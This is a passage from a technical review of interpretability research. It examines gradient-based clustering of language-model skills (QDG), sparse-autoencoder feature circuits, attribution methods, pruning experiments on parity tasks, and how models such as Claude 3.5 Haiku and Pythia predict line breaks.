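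A matrix this sparse is practical to store because its non-zero entries, about 600 million of them, take up a few gigabytes. A dense matrix of the same shape would have 570 billion entries and take up 2,300 GB. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, also notes that a dense projection matrix would be too large to store. Compression reduces the storage for all 100,000 gradients from 7,600 GB to 12 GB, or 120 KB per gradient.

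Random projection roughly preserves angles because the random signs cancel on average. The dot product of two compressed gradients is

$$(R^\top g)\cdot(R^\top h) = \sum_{j}\sum_{a,b} R_{aj}R_{bj}\,g_a h_b$$

where $j$ runs over the 30,000 columns and $a$ and $b$ over the parameters. If $a$ and $b$ are different, $R_{aj}R_{bj}$ is zero on average. If they are the same, it averages 32/30,000. The expected value of the whole sum is therefore $32\,(g \cdot h)$, and the factor of 32 drops out of the cosine.

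What remains is random error. For two unrelated gradients, its typical size is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{30{,}000}} \approx 0.006$$

and it is smaller for gradients that point in similar directions. Even the largest error among the 5 billion pairs should be only about 0.04. That is small next to a cosine of 0.2 or 0.6, although the projection would hide relationships with cosines of 0.01 or less. The sparse matrix is about as accurate as a dense one unless both gradients have most of their weight in the same thousand or so parameters.

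The error depends on the number of compressed dimensions, not the number of parameters, so 30,000 dimensions would preserve angles equally well for a model with 10 billion parameters. The projection would be harder, because $R$ would have 320 billion non-zero entries and the program would have to form each 40 GB gradient before compressing it.

### K-means in place of spectral clustering

Marks and colleagues considered spectral clustering intractable for 100,000 samples, so they applied k-means directly to the compressed gradients. K-means compares each sample with the cluster centres instead of with every other sample, so it doesn't need a similarity matrix. With 4,000 clusters, one round of comparisons would take about $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or a little over a second at the A100's top speed.

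Changing the algorithm also changes what counts as a cluster. Spectral clustering can put two dissimilar samples in the same group if a chain of similar samples connects them, whereas k-means requires every member to be near the group's centre. A skill whose gradients vary gradually from one kind of text to another could therefore form one spectral cluster but several k-means clusters.

K-means avoids the baseline similarity of 0.5 that weakens the original method, but it still tends to split common skills before separating rare ones. It is designed to minimise the total squared distance between samples and their cluster centres. The earlier example was a cluster of 500 samples in two halves, with cosines of 0.6 within each half and 0.4 between them. If all gradients have length one, splitting that cluster into its halves lowers the total by about 50, while separating a distinct cluster of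 25 samples from a large, unrelated group lowers it by only about 15.

These figures assume that every gradient has length one. The squared distance between two such gradients is $2 - 2C$, where $C$ is their cosine similarity, so k-means groups samples by direction. Without normalisation, length can matter more than direction. Two gradients of length 0.01 at right angles are 0.014 apart, while two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart. Very confident predictions tend to have very short gradients, so k-means could group them together whatever skills they used.

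Marks and colleagues did not report whether they normalised the gradients before applying k-means, or how many clusters they used. The guide to their released code covers finding circuits and downloading finished clusters, but not the clustering itself. Normalising the compressed gradients adds almost no computation, so it is worth doing when repeating the experiment.

A form of spectral clustering would also have been possible at this size. After compression, the A100 could compute all 5 billion cosines in less than a minute at top speed. Keeping only each sample's 50 nearest neighbours would leave about 5 million links instead of a 40 GB matrix, and would also remove the baseline.

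### Methods from training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Many of its methods compare the gradient for a prediction with the gradients for training examples, so researchers have had to make gradient comparisons work for models far larger than Pythia-70M. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each.

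The library can store the layer inputs $x$ and error signals $\delta$ separately instead of multiplying them to form full gradients. If a weight matrix has $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs and the text has $T$ positions, the separate vectors take up $T(N_i + N_o)$ numbers instead of $N_i N_o$. For a 512-by-2,048 matrix in one of Pythia's MLPs, this saves space if the context is shorter than 410 tokens. In a model ten times as wide, the limit is about 4,100 tokens.

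Comparing samples as separate vectors is slower, because the program must compare every position in one text with every position in the other. Liu and colleagues therefore use whichever form needs fewer operations. When each gradient takes part in thousands of comparisons, as in QDG, separate vectors are faster only for contexts shorter than about 20 tokens in Pythia's MLPs, or 64 tokens in the wider model. The last layer's MLP is an exception because only the final position counts, so 2,560 numbers can replace about a million with no loss of accuracy.

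The libraries can also separate the gradients of many texts processed together, which would speed up QDG's gradient computation. But their token-level scores can't replace per-token gradients, because when the loss covers a whole passage, the error signal at one position combines that position's effects on all later predictions. QDG needs the gradient of the loss on one answer token, so each sample still needs its own backward pass, though many samples can share a batch.

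#### Projecting each layer separately

Another common technique multiplies each $x$ and each $\delta$ by its own small random matrix before combining them. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to avoid the large projection matrices that full gradients require. The full gradient never has to be held in memory. If each vector has 64 dimensions after projection, a weight matrix contributes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers to the compressed gradient.

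This technique works for single tokens, but with larger errors than an ordinary projection to the same number of dimensions. When two samples have almost the same layer input but unrelated error signals, the estimate of their similarity depends on comparing the error signals in only 64 dimensions. Its typical error is then $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 dimensions. This case could be common if many layer inputs in Pythia are nearly parallel, as the keyword vectors from its second-to-last layer were.

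Errors from different weight matrices partly cancel. If the gradient is spread evenly over Pythia's 24 attention and MLP matrices, the combined error is about 0.026. That is small enough to detect a cosine of 0.2 but more than four times the error of the sparse projection, even though the compressed gradient has three times as many numbers.

Li and colleagues also reduced storage by approximating each compressed gradient matrix as the product of two vectors. In one test with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, an earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. The approximation cut the total to 11 seconds, and handling curvature with less computation cut it to 7. Per-token gradients may suit this approximation well because in the last layer's MLP they are already products of two vectors, and in lower layers many positions may contribute little to a prediction.

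Many entries in a per-sample gradient are close to zero, so *GraSS* (2025) discards entries before projecting the rest. A variant compressed gradients from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 165% faster than earlier methods. QDG could use this method if the discarded entries had little effect on the cosines. A few thousand Pythia gradients would be enough to check this.

#### Correcting for curvature

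Many attribution methods also account for curvature, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. *Under the Influence* measures similarity by

$$\cos\left(H^{-1/2}g,\; H^{-1/2}h\right)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is QDG's cosine after a rescaling that shrinks directions of high curvature. The full $H$ for Pythia's 19 million parameters would have about $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, one of the most widely used approximations, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its error signals.

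EK-FAC would work with single-token gradients and may be worth the extra computation. It would weaken directions that most gradients share, such as those caused by nearly parallel layer inputs, and make the result depend less on how the network is parameterized. But it would also change which samples count as similar, so the clusters would differ from the original ones.

It also matters whether curvature is computed before or after projection. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that a projection can preserve distances between gradients and still give inaccurate results when a method inverts the curvature matrix. If curvature is computed after projection, exact results require at least as many projected dimensions as the rank of the original curvature matrix (the number of independent directions it contains). A curvature matrix estimated from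 10,000 gradients has a rank of at most 10,000, so 30,000 dimensions can be enough, but with 100,000 gradients the rank could exceed 30,000. Adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction relaxes this requirement but makes the correction less complete.

### Running QDG on a larger model

With these methods, QDG should be practical on a model with 10 billion parameters. Computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter for each token of context. For 100,000 samples with 500 tokens of context each, that is $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about seven hours on one A100 running at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit numbers. If the model had 32 layers with four weight matrices each, and every matrix contributed 4,096 numbers to each gradient, the compressed gradients would take up about 210 GB. The random error would be about 0.011 under the same assumptions as for Pythia.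 Finding circuits for the clusters would take more computation, since it requires sparse autoencoders trained on the same model.

Nobody appears to have published a QDG run on a model larger than Pythia-70M. The closest is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which applied a related method to Gemma-3 4B, using gradients for 5,000 whole documents and only 2.2 million added parameters.

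## Finding a feature circuit for each cluster

After clustering, Marks and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for the internal parts that cause it to predict each cluster's answer tokens, and for the connections among those parts. The procedure produces thousands of circuits from raw text without anyone specifying a behaviour in advance. Earlier research on circuits relied on people to choose a behaviour and write prompts that isolated it.

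### Sparse autoencoders

To be useful, a circuit needs parts that people can interpret. Single neurons seldom qualify, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Such a network rewrites one of the model's activation vectors, $x$, as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i \geq 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the error term $\epsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

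$$\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

so the SAE has to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping most features at zero. The constant $\lambda$, here 0.1, sets the balance between these aims.

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on about 2 billion tokens from The Pile. One SAE is for Pythia's embeddings, and each of the six layers has three more, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds its output to. Each SAE takes a vector of 512 numbers as input and has 32,768 features. Together, the SAEs have about 640 million parameters, nine times as many as Pythia.

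The features explain between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but the remainder still has a substantial effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the average loss on ordinary text by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, while the clustered tokens all had losses below 0.1 or 0.3 nats. The increase may be smaller for confident predictions, but a circuit built from features alone could easily fail to reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. Marks and colleagues therefore kept the remainder in the circuit as error terms, which leaves the model's output exactly the same, though nobody can interpret those terms.

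Machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. Features with large effects averaged 62 in one circuit and 82 in another.

### Indirect effects

A feature can be active without influencing the prediction. To find the ones that matter, Marks and colleagues estimated each part's indirect effect, which is the change in some output measure $m$ when that part takes a different value. With a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the new value can come from the second prompt:

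$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a = a') - m(x)$$

Here $a$ is the part's activation on the original prompt $x$, and $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt. The rest of the model runs as usual on $x$, so the formula isolates the influence of $a$.

Clusters consist of unrelated passages from The Pile, which have no matching second prompt, so the feature's new value is zero. The measure is the loss on the answer token, $-\log P(\text{answer})$, and a positive effect means the feature was helping to predict the answer. If removing a feature lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.70, its indirect effect is $\log(0.95/0.70)$, or about 0.31 nats. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, regards setting parts to zero as generally unprincipled, but makes an exception for SAE features because zero is their normal value.

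Calculating these effects exactly would take one run of the model for each part. Attribution patching is a much cheaper approximation, which assumes that $m$ changes in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every part at once. Integrated gradients is more accurate because it averages the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one:

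$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \Big|_{\alpha a + (1-\alpha)a'}\right) \cdot (a' - a)$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$ points, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9.

The choice between attribution patching and integrated gradients matters for confident predictions, where the loss is almost flat. Suppose the odds on the answer are $e^3$ to 1, a probability of 0.95, and one feature contributes all of the log-odds of 3. Removing it lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.64 nats. Attribution patching estimates an increase of only 0.14, because it uses the gradient at the original prediction, where the loss hardly changes. Integrated gradients with ten points estimates 0.71.

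Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with exact effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients largely corrected this, so they used that method for their circuits. But the prompts came from a grammar task in which $m$ was the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms. That measure doesn't flatten out when the model is confident, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for clusters.

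### From a cluster to a circuit

The pipeline has six steps.

1. Select tokens that the model predicts confidently, represent each sample by a vector, and cluster the vectors.
2. For each cluster, run the model on its samples and record every SAE feature and error term.
3. Estimate the effect on $-\log P(\text{answer})$ of setting each feature or error term to zero.
4. Add up each part's effects over all positions in the text, then average over the samples in the cluster.
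5. Keep the parts whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold $T_N$. These are the nodes of the circuit.
6. Estimate the effect of each connection between nodes, and keep those above a second threshold, $T_E$.

The weight of a connection from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ is the product of two influences, the direct influence of $u$ on $d$ and the influence of $d$ on the loss:

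$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to d} = \nabla_d m \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (0 - u)$$

The derivative $\partial d/\partial u$ holds all the nodes between $u$ and $d$ fixed, so influence that passes through a third node doesn't count towards this connection.

Step 4 is necessary because position 12 in one passage doesn't correspond to position 12 in another. Marks and colleagues kept positions separate for prompts that followed a template, so their circuits, unlike the cluster circuits, show where in the sentence each feature acts.

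Averaging over samples also hides which samples use which features. A feature with an effect of 1.2 nats on a quarter of the samples and none on the rest has an average effect of 0.3 nats, the same as a feature with an effect of 0.3 nats on every sample. A threshold of 0.4 would exclude both. A circuit with two sets of features could therefore mean that each sample relies on both sets, or that the cluster contains two kinds of sample.

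### Which method produced the clusters

Marks and colleagues tried five kinds of vector in step 1:

- the model's ordinary activations, either from the last few positions or added up over the whole context
- the activations of SAE features, combined over positions in the same ways
- the estimated indirect effects of the ordinary activations on the answer
- the estimated indirect effects of the SAE features
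- parameter gradients, as in QDG

They used spectral clustering for the first four and k-means for the last.

The two clusters that Marks and colleagues analysed in detail, numbers 382 and 475, probably came from a variant other than QDG. The best evidence is the slides for a conference talk in April 2025, in which they described the pipeline as collecting SAE activations, clustering them, and then finding circuits. On the project's website, they write that they discovered the behaviours with the clustering approach of Michaud and colleagues, which sounds like gradient clustering. In an early version of the paper, they referred more loosely to "variants of the quanta discovery approach" based on activations, gradients or both, and did not specify which variant produced the two clusters.

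So the two clusters probably came from SAE activations, though the slides may simplify a project that used several methods. Without knowing more, we shouldn't treat these circuits as evidence about QDG. QDG's cluster of numbered sequences, cluster 50, came from a different run with different filters, and Michaud and colleagues did not compute a circuit for it.

The variants can also fail in different ways. An activation vector includes everything the model represents about a passage, such as its topic and style, even if it doesn't affect the next token. Indirect effects give little weight to features that don't influence the prediction, so they are better suited to finding mechanisms. But because they are computed from the loss on the answer token, they may share some of QDG's tendency to group samples with the same answer.

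### Number sequences and the word "to"

Cluster 382 contains samples in which the model continues a sequence of numbers, such as the steps in a set of instructions or the entries in a list of integers, which looks like a single skill. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for this cluster using thresholds of 0.4 for nodes and 0.04 for connections. Its earliest features respond to particular number tokens such as "3", and later ones respond to the same number in other forms, including "iii" and "Three".

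Two kinds of feature then contribute to the prediction. Succession features in the attention output of layer 3 promote the next item after many different numbers and letters. Induction features are narrower, and each detects a repeated string followed by one particular number. The two kinds combine in layer 5, where the most active feature promotes "4" in lists whose items all begin with the same string, as in "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3".

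Cluster 475 contains samples whose answer is "to" before a verb. Its circuit, with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.001, begins with features that detect verbs such as "remember" and "require", which often take an infinitive. It then divides into two routes. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both routes reach the output through layer 5 without fully merging.

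Marks and colleagues concluded that each cluster was a union of distinct mechanisms. The case for this is stronger for cluster 475 than for cluster 382. In cluster 475, the word before "to" is usually either a verb or adjective that takes an infinitive, or the object of one, so most samples should rely mainly on one mechanism. In cluster 382, the induction and succession features work together, so they could equally be successive stages of a single mechanism. The narrow induction features are better evidence for several mechanisms, since a feature for the number 3 doesn't help continue a list after 7.

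The number of quanta in these clusters depends on how finely one divides the computation, and the theory of quanta gives no rule for dividing it. The circuits reveal structure that can't be seen in the text. For example, someone who read only the samples in cluster 475 would see one rule of grammar.

### What the researchers measured

Marks and colleagues tested some of their circuits thoroughly, but not the ones they found for clusters. The main tests used subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". They wrote $m(C)$ for the average value of the measure when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other part is stuck at its average activation. The faithfulness of the circuit is

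$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit, with every part stuck at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages.

About 100 nodes were enough to account for most of Pythia's performance on new sentences, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to account for half of the performance. These scores leave out the first third of each model, where features respond to specific words that may not occur in the new sentences. The scores also depend on the error terms, since performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed those of the residual stream.

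The circuits they labelled and explained were smaller still. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", they chose a threshold that left 86 nodes in Pythia, few enough to examine by hand. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, so the explanation that people can read covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

No such scores exist for clusters 382 and 475, or any of the thousands of others. Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and their circuits "an important open problem". Testing faithfulness, one part of this problem, would take little work because it requires only a measure and some samples. Researchers could find each circuit from half of a cluster and test it on the other half, although small clusters would give noisy scores.

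Another experiment indirectly supports their method for finding cluster circuits. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then found the classifier's circuit the same way as for clusters, setting features to zero and adding up effects over positions. A person judged that 55 of the circuit's 67 features had nothing to do with profession. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 62% to 88%, and reduced how often its answers matched the subject's gender from 87% to 54%. Removing 55 random features changed almost nothing.

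So the procedure can find features that influence an output, and people can often tell what those features do. The experiment didn't test the connections between features, or whether the circuit included everything that mattered. It also involved binary classification instead of next-token prediction.

### Causes that the method misses

In the circuit for cluster 382, a general succession feature in layer 3 recognises what comes next in a sequence. The feature has no incoming connections, so the circuit doesn't show how the model computes it. Mueller, who had also worked on the original circuits, returned to this cluster to look for the causes of the succession feature instead of the causes of the final prediction.

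This produced a much fuller account. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect series of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing series. In a parallel chain, the first features detect all commas and later ones detect only commas inside lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, so it may be less general than it first appeared.

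The original circuit left these features out because their effects on the output were too small to pass the thresholds. Mueller traces this to a general problem. If B depends on A, and C depends on B, it doesn't follow that C depends on A. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked only because of the boulder and survived only because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, A can strongly affect B in a network and still make little difference to the output, because other parts compensate.

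Including every local cause would make circuits too large to read. Mueller's new circuit already contained features for citations in a particular format, apparently because cluster 382 includes many such citations. Such features reflect the choice of samples more than how the model counts.

A method that tests parts one at a time may also miss redundant parts. If two parts can each produce a prediction alone, removing either one changes little, so the method may miss both. Researchers have also found backup components that take over when the usual one stops working. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated full redundancy between simultaneously active parts of a large language model. Mueller adds that the effects of several causes normally add up, so each should be detectable.

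Adding up may not be enough for the confident predictions used in clustering. Suppose that the log-odds of an answer are −1 without two features in different layers, and that each feature adds 4. With both features the log-odds are 7, so the model gives the answer a probability of about 99.9%. Removing one feature lowers the log-odds to 3, but the probability is still about 95%, so the loss rises by only 0.05 nats, far below the threshold of 0.4 for cluster 382. Removing both raises the loss by 1.31 nats. Measuring effects on the log-odds instead of the loss would avoid this problem, since each feature would then have an effect of 4.

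Mueller recommends removing parts in combination, and also activating parts on inputs where they are normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. Testing every combination is impossible, so a practical search would have to add or remove parts greedily.

### Applying the method to other models

A later project used a version of the same method to try to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of five prompts, the researchers examined the feature with the largest effect on the prediction. That feature clearly promoted the model's most likely next token in only two cases: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Even in those cases, the features feeding into it didn't help explain the prediction, because some had no clear meaning and one that seemed to represent casual exclamations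 appeared in both circuits.

The researchers concluded that features that each describe a single point in the model can't be combined into a full explanation. They considered cross-layer transcoders more promising. These are a kind of dictionary in which one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers.

Five prompts are too few to justify such a general conclusion. The project also used the simpler gradient estimate, which is unreliable when the model is confident. It explained single predictions, whereas a cluster circuit averages over many samples, which reduces effects specific to one passage. The model gave "question" a probability of only 6%, so that token would not have passed the filter for clustering. But the complaint about connections is serious, because most of the insight in the published cluster circuits comes from people's interpretations of individual features,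 and nobody has shown that the connections add much.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a much larger model, places SAEs only in the residual stream and only at intervals, which avoids training several for every layer. It learns a mask that switches each feature on or off, instead of scoring features one at a time. This worked significantly better than applying a threshold to scores from attribution patching or integrated gradients. Because the mask selects features jointly, it can in principle account for their interactions. However, learning a separate mask for each of thousands of clusters would take more computation, and a mask learned from a few dozen samples might overfit.

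SAEs may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the subject-verb tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found neuron circuits as small and faithful as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, after its final weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when it computes gradients and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

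MLP activations also did better than the other neuron bases when the search used no matching prompts and took zero as the alternative value, as in the cluster pipeline. Replacing SAE features with MLP activations would remove two of the pipeline's main weaknesses, the need to train SAEs and the error terms that nobody can interpret. It would also make circuits practical for larger models that have no SAEs.

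The result may not carry over to Pythia. Llama's MLPs contain gates, which multiply one set of values by another, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the gates may help explain why Llama's neuron circuits are so small. Pythia's MLPs have no gates. The faithfulness tests also used the same grammar task as before, so they don't show that neuron circuits would work for the varied predictions in a cluster.

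Small circuits can still be hard to interpret. For one question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, for concepts such as "Texas" and "capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. This is good evidence about the selected neurons, but with thousands of clusters, the selection would have to be automated.

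## Testing whether a cluster shares one mechanism

QDG uses the similarity of two gradients to judge whether a model predicts two tokens by the same mechanism. Michaud and colleagues called this proxy crude. They claimed only that the gradients for a shared module "may be nonzero and similar", and they offered the clusters as examples of skills for others to study. Reading more into a cluster requires two assumptions:

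- If two samples share a mechanism, their gradients are similar.
- If two samples have similar gradients, they share a mechanism.

QDG will split one skill across several clusters if samples that share a mechanism have dissimilar gradients, and it will group several skills into one cluster if samples with similar gradients use different mechanisms. Either problem can occur without the other. If both occur, the number of clusters is not a reliable estimate of the number of skills.

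QDG had trouble grouping induction samples, which is the main evidence that a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee similar gradients. The parity experiment is the main evidence that a shared mechanism tends to produce similar gradients, but each parity subtask always uses the same three input bits, while induction has to copy whatever the text contains.

Similar gradients may not indicate a shared mechanism. Samples with the same answer token tend to have similar gradients regardless of how the model predicts that token, and in most clusters all the samples share one answer token. The circuits for clusters 382 and 475 also seemed to combine several mechanisms, though those clusters probably came from another variant of the method.

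The parity result is little help here, because gradients can be more similar on average within a skill and still produce many false matches. Suppose that one pair of samples in 400 shares a mechanism, that 80% of those pairs have similar gradients, and that 1% of all other pairs do too. The proportion of similar pairs that share a mechanism is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0025}{0.8 \times 0.0025 + 0.01 \times 0.9975} \approx 0.17$$

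Unrelated pairs far outnumber related ones, so even an uncommon coincidence, such as having the same answer, can account for most of the similar pairs.

### Whether skills have their own parameters

Comparing gradients makes most sense if every skill has its own parameters. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested a similar idea by trying to extract single skills from trained networks. They wanted to turn large general models into small specialised ones, which would be easy if each skill had its own neurons and all the other neurons could be removed.

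They used a hierarchical version of multitask sparse parity. Several control bits can now be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the task bits that belong to the chosen subtasks. No two subtasks share a task bit. If subtask 1 uses bits 1 to 3 and subtask 2 uses bits 4 to 6, an input with both control bits on requires the parity of all six. A network that already knows the subtasks has a shortcut, because

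$$\text{parity}(I_1 \cup I_2) = \text{parity}(I_1) \oplus \text{parity}(I_2)$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two sets of bits and $\oplus$ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0.

One experiment had four subtasks of four bits each, plus a composite task that needed all 16 bits. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned it from the full mixture, and they took longer. A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the subtask parities and the next layer combines them. If so, the composite skill has few parameters of its own, since most of its computation happens in parts the simpler skills also use.

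For the pruning experiments, they trained networks on two separate families of tasks, A and B. Each family had three subtasks of three bits and a composite of all three. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the average loss on composite A, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons first.

Accuracy on composite A fell quickly during pruning, but a further 1,000 training steps on that task restored it, even in more heavily pruned networks. Part of the mechanism must have survived, because such brief training on composite samples alone could not have taught the skill from scratch. But in networks pruned as far as composite A could tolerate, a little more training often restored some performance on composite B too, which suggests that some neurons served both families.

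How much the skills overlapped depended heavily on the random seed. In some networks, pruning for A permanently eliminated B. The tasks were the same every time, so whether a skill has its own neurons depends partly on chance during training. QDG could therefore produce different clusters for two networks with identical skills.

The researchers could separate the skills by training on composite A with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero:

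$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron. After 10,000 steps, the network could be pruned further than before, and composite B could not be recovered at any level of pruning. The skill can therefore fit into fewer neurons, but the penalty may have moved it into them, so the result doesn't show which neurons held it before.

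Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. They removed the parts with the smallest estimated effect on the loss for Python files, then retrained the model. This took less data than training a small model from scratch or to imitate a larger one, and pruning also outperformed both methods on a test with handwritten digits. But after moderate retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well, and they found no sign of a separate set of Python neurons.

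This is weaker evidence against QDG than it may seem, because predicting Python files takes many skills, including predicting the ordinary English in comments, and so is much broader than a quantum. The estimated effects also correlated only moderately with the true ones, and the researchers acknowledged that a better pruning strategy might have separated the skills. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in a larger Llama model, so some narrow skills depend on few neurons, though those neurons may also have other uses.

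QDG can also work when skills share parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters, and one skill's gradients point along $(1, 1)$ while another's point along $(1, -1)$. Both skills use both parameters, yet the cosine between their gradients is zero. So QDG requires skills to have different gradient directions in parameter space, which is a weaker requirement than using different parameters. A space with 19 million dimensions has room for many directions.

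The pruning experiments therefore cast doubt on the idea of separate modules, but they don't show that QDG would confuse the skills. The same parity networks would be good for testing this because their skills are known and how much those skills overlap varies by seed. Researchers could check whether QDG makes more mistakes in the networks where pruning separates the skills less cleanly.

### How a model decides where to break a line

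Of QDG's clusters, cluster 100, which contains line breaks in text with a limited line length, has the strongest evidence for a real mechanism. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts such line breaks, and they cite QDG's cluster as an earlier observation of the behaviour. When they wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

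The computation has four main parts.

1. The model counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads in the first layer look back towards that break. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens in between, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the total.
2. It measures the width of earlier lines in a similar way, using a partly different set of heads, and stores the result at the line-break tokens.
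3. Other heads compare the two numbers. Each attends strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is a certain distance short of the full width. Several heads tuned to different distances together indicate how many characters remain.
4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it would otherwise predict, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

Haiku represents each character count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its activations, rather than as a single quantity that grows along the line. An attention head can rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets the head detect when a line of any width is about to end.

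Gurnee and colleagues confirmed much of this by intervening in the model. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the loss only when the next token was a line break. Substituting a different count in one prompt changed whether the model broke the line. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Some of the counting heads attended to these characters as well as the previous line break, which disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction.

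This is strong evidence that the behaviour has a mechanism, and that the same mechanism works for many line widths in Haiku. QDG had picked out a behaviour worth studying. But Pythia-70M is far smaller than Haiku, and nobody has shown that it breaks lines in the same way.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) has no figures for Pythia-70M, but its results for two larger Pythia models provide some evidence. Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested whether the models predicted the line breaks. Pythia-160M did so 36.1% of the time and Pythia-410M 63.8%. They also fitted a linear formula to each model's activations to recover the position in the line. At the best layer, the formula explained 74% of the variance in position for Pythia-160M and 72% for Pythia-410M. The smaller model was much worse at predicting breaks even though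 its position in the line was slightly easier to recover, so recovering position from a model's activations is not enough to show that the mechanism is present.

Pythia-410M gave line breaks an average probability of 0.39 where they belonged, but QDG kept only predictions with a probability above 0.90, so the samples in cluster 100 must be unusually easy. This may be because their lines are shorter, since most wrapped text is narrower than 150 characters, or because the model memorised some passages, such as the software licence among the published samples.

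The work on Haiku also can't show whether cluster 100 isolates line-width breaks from other kinds, because a shared answer token could have brought its samples together. Researchers could test this by wrapping the same passages at 40 and 70 characters and adding some paragraph endings that the model predicts with equal confidence. They would first need to confirm that the model uses one mechanism at both widths. If QDG then separated the two widths, it would have split a shared mechanism. If it mixed wrapped lines with paragraph endings, it would probably have grouped them by answer token. Pythia-410M would be a better subject than the 70-million-parameter model, because it performs the task fairly well.

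### Sorting examples by circuit

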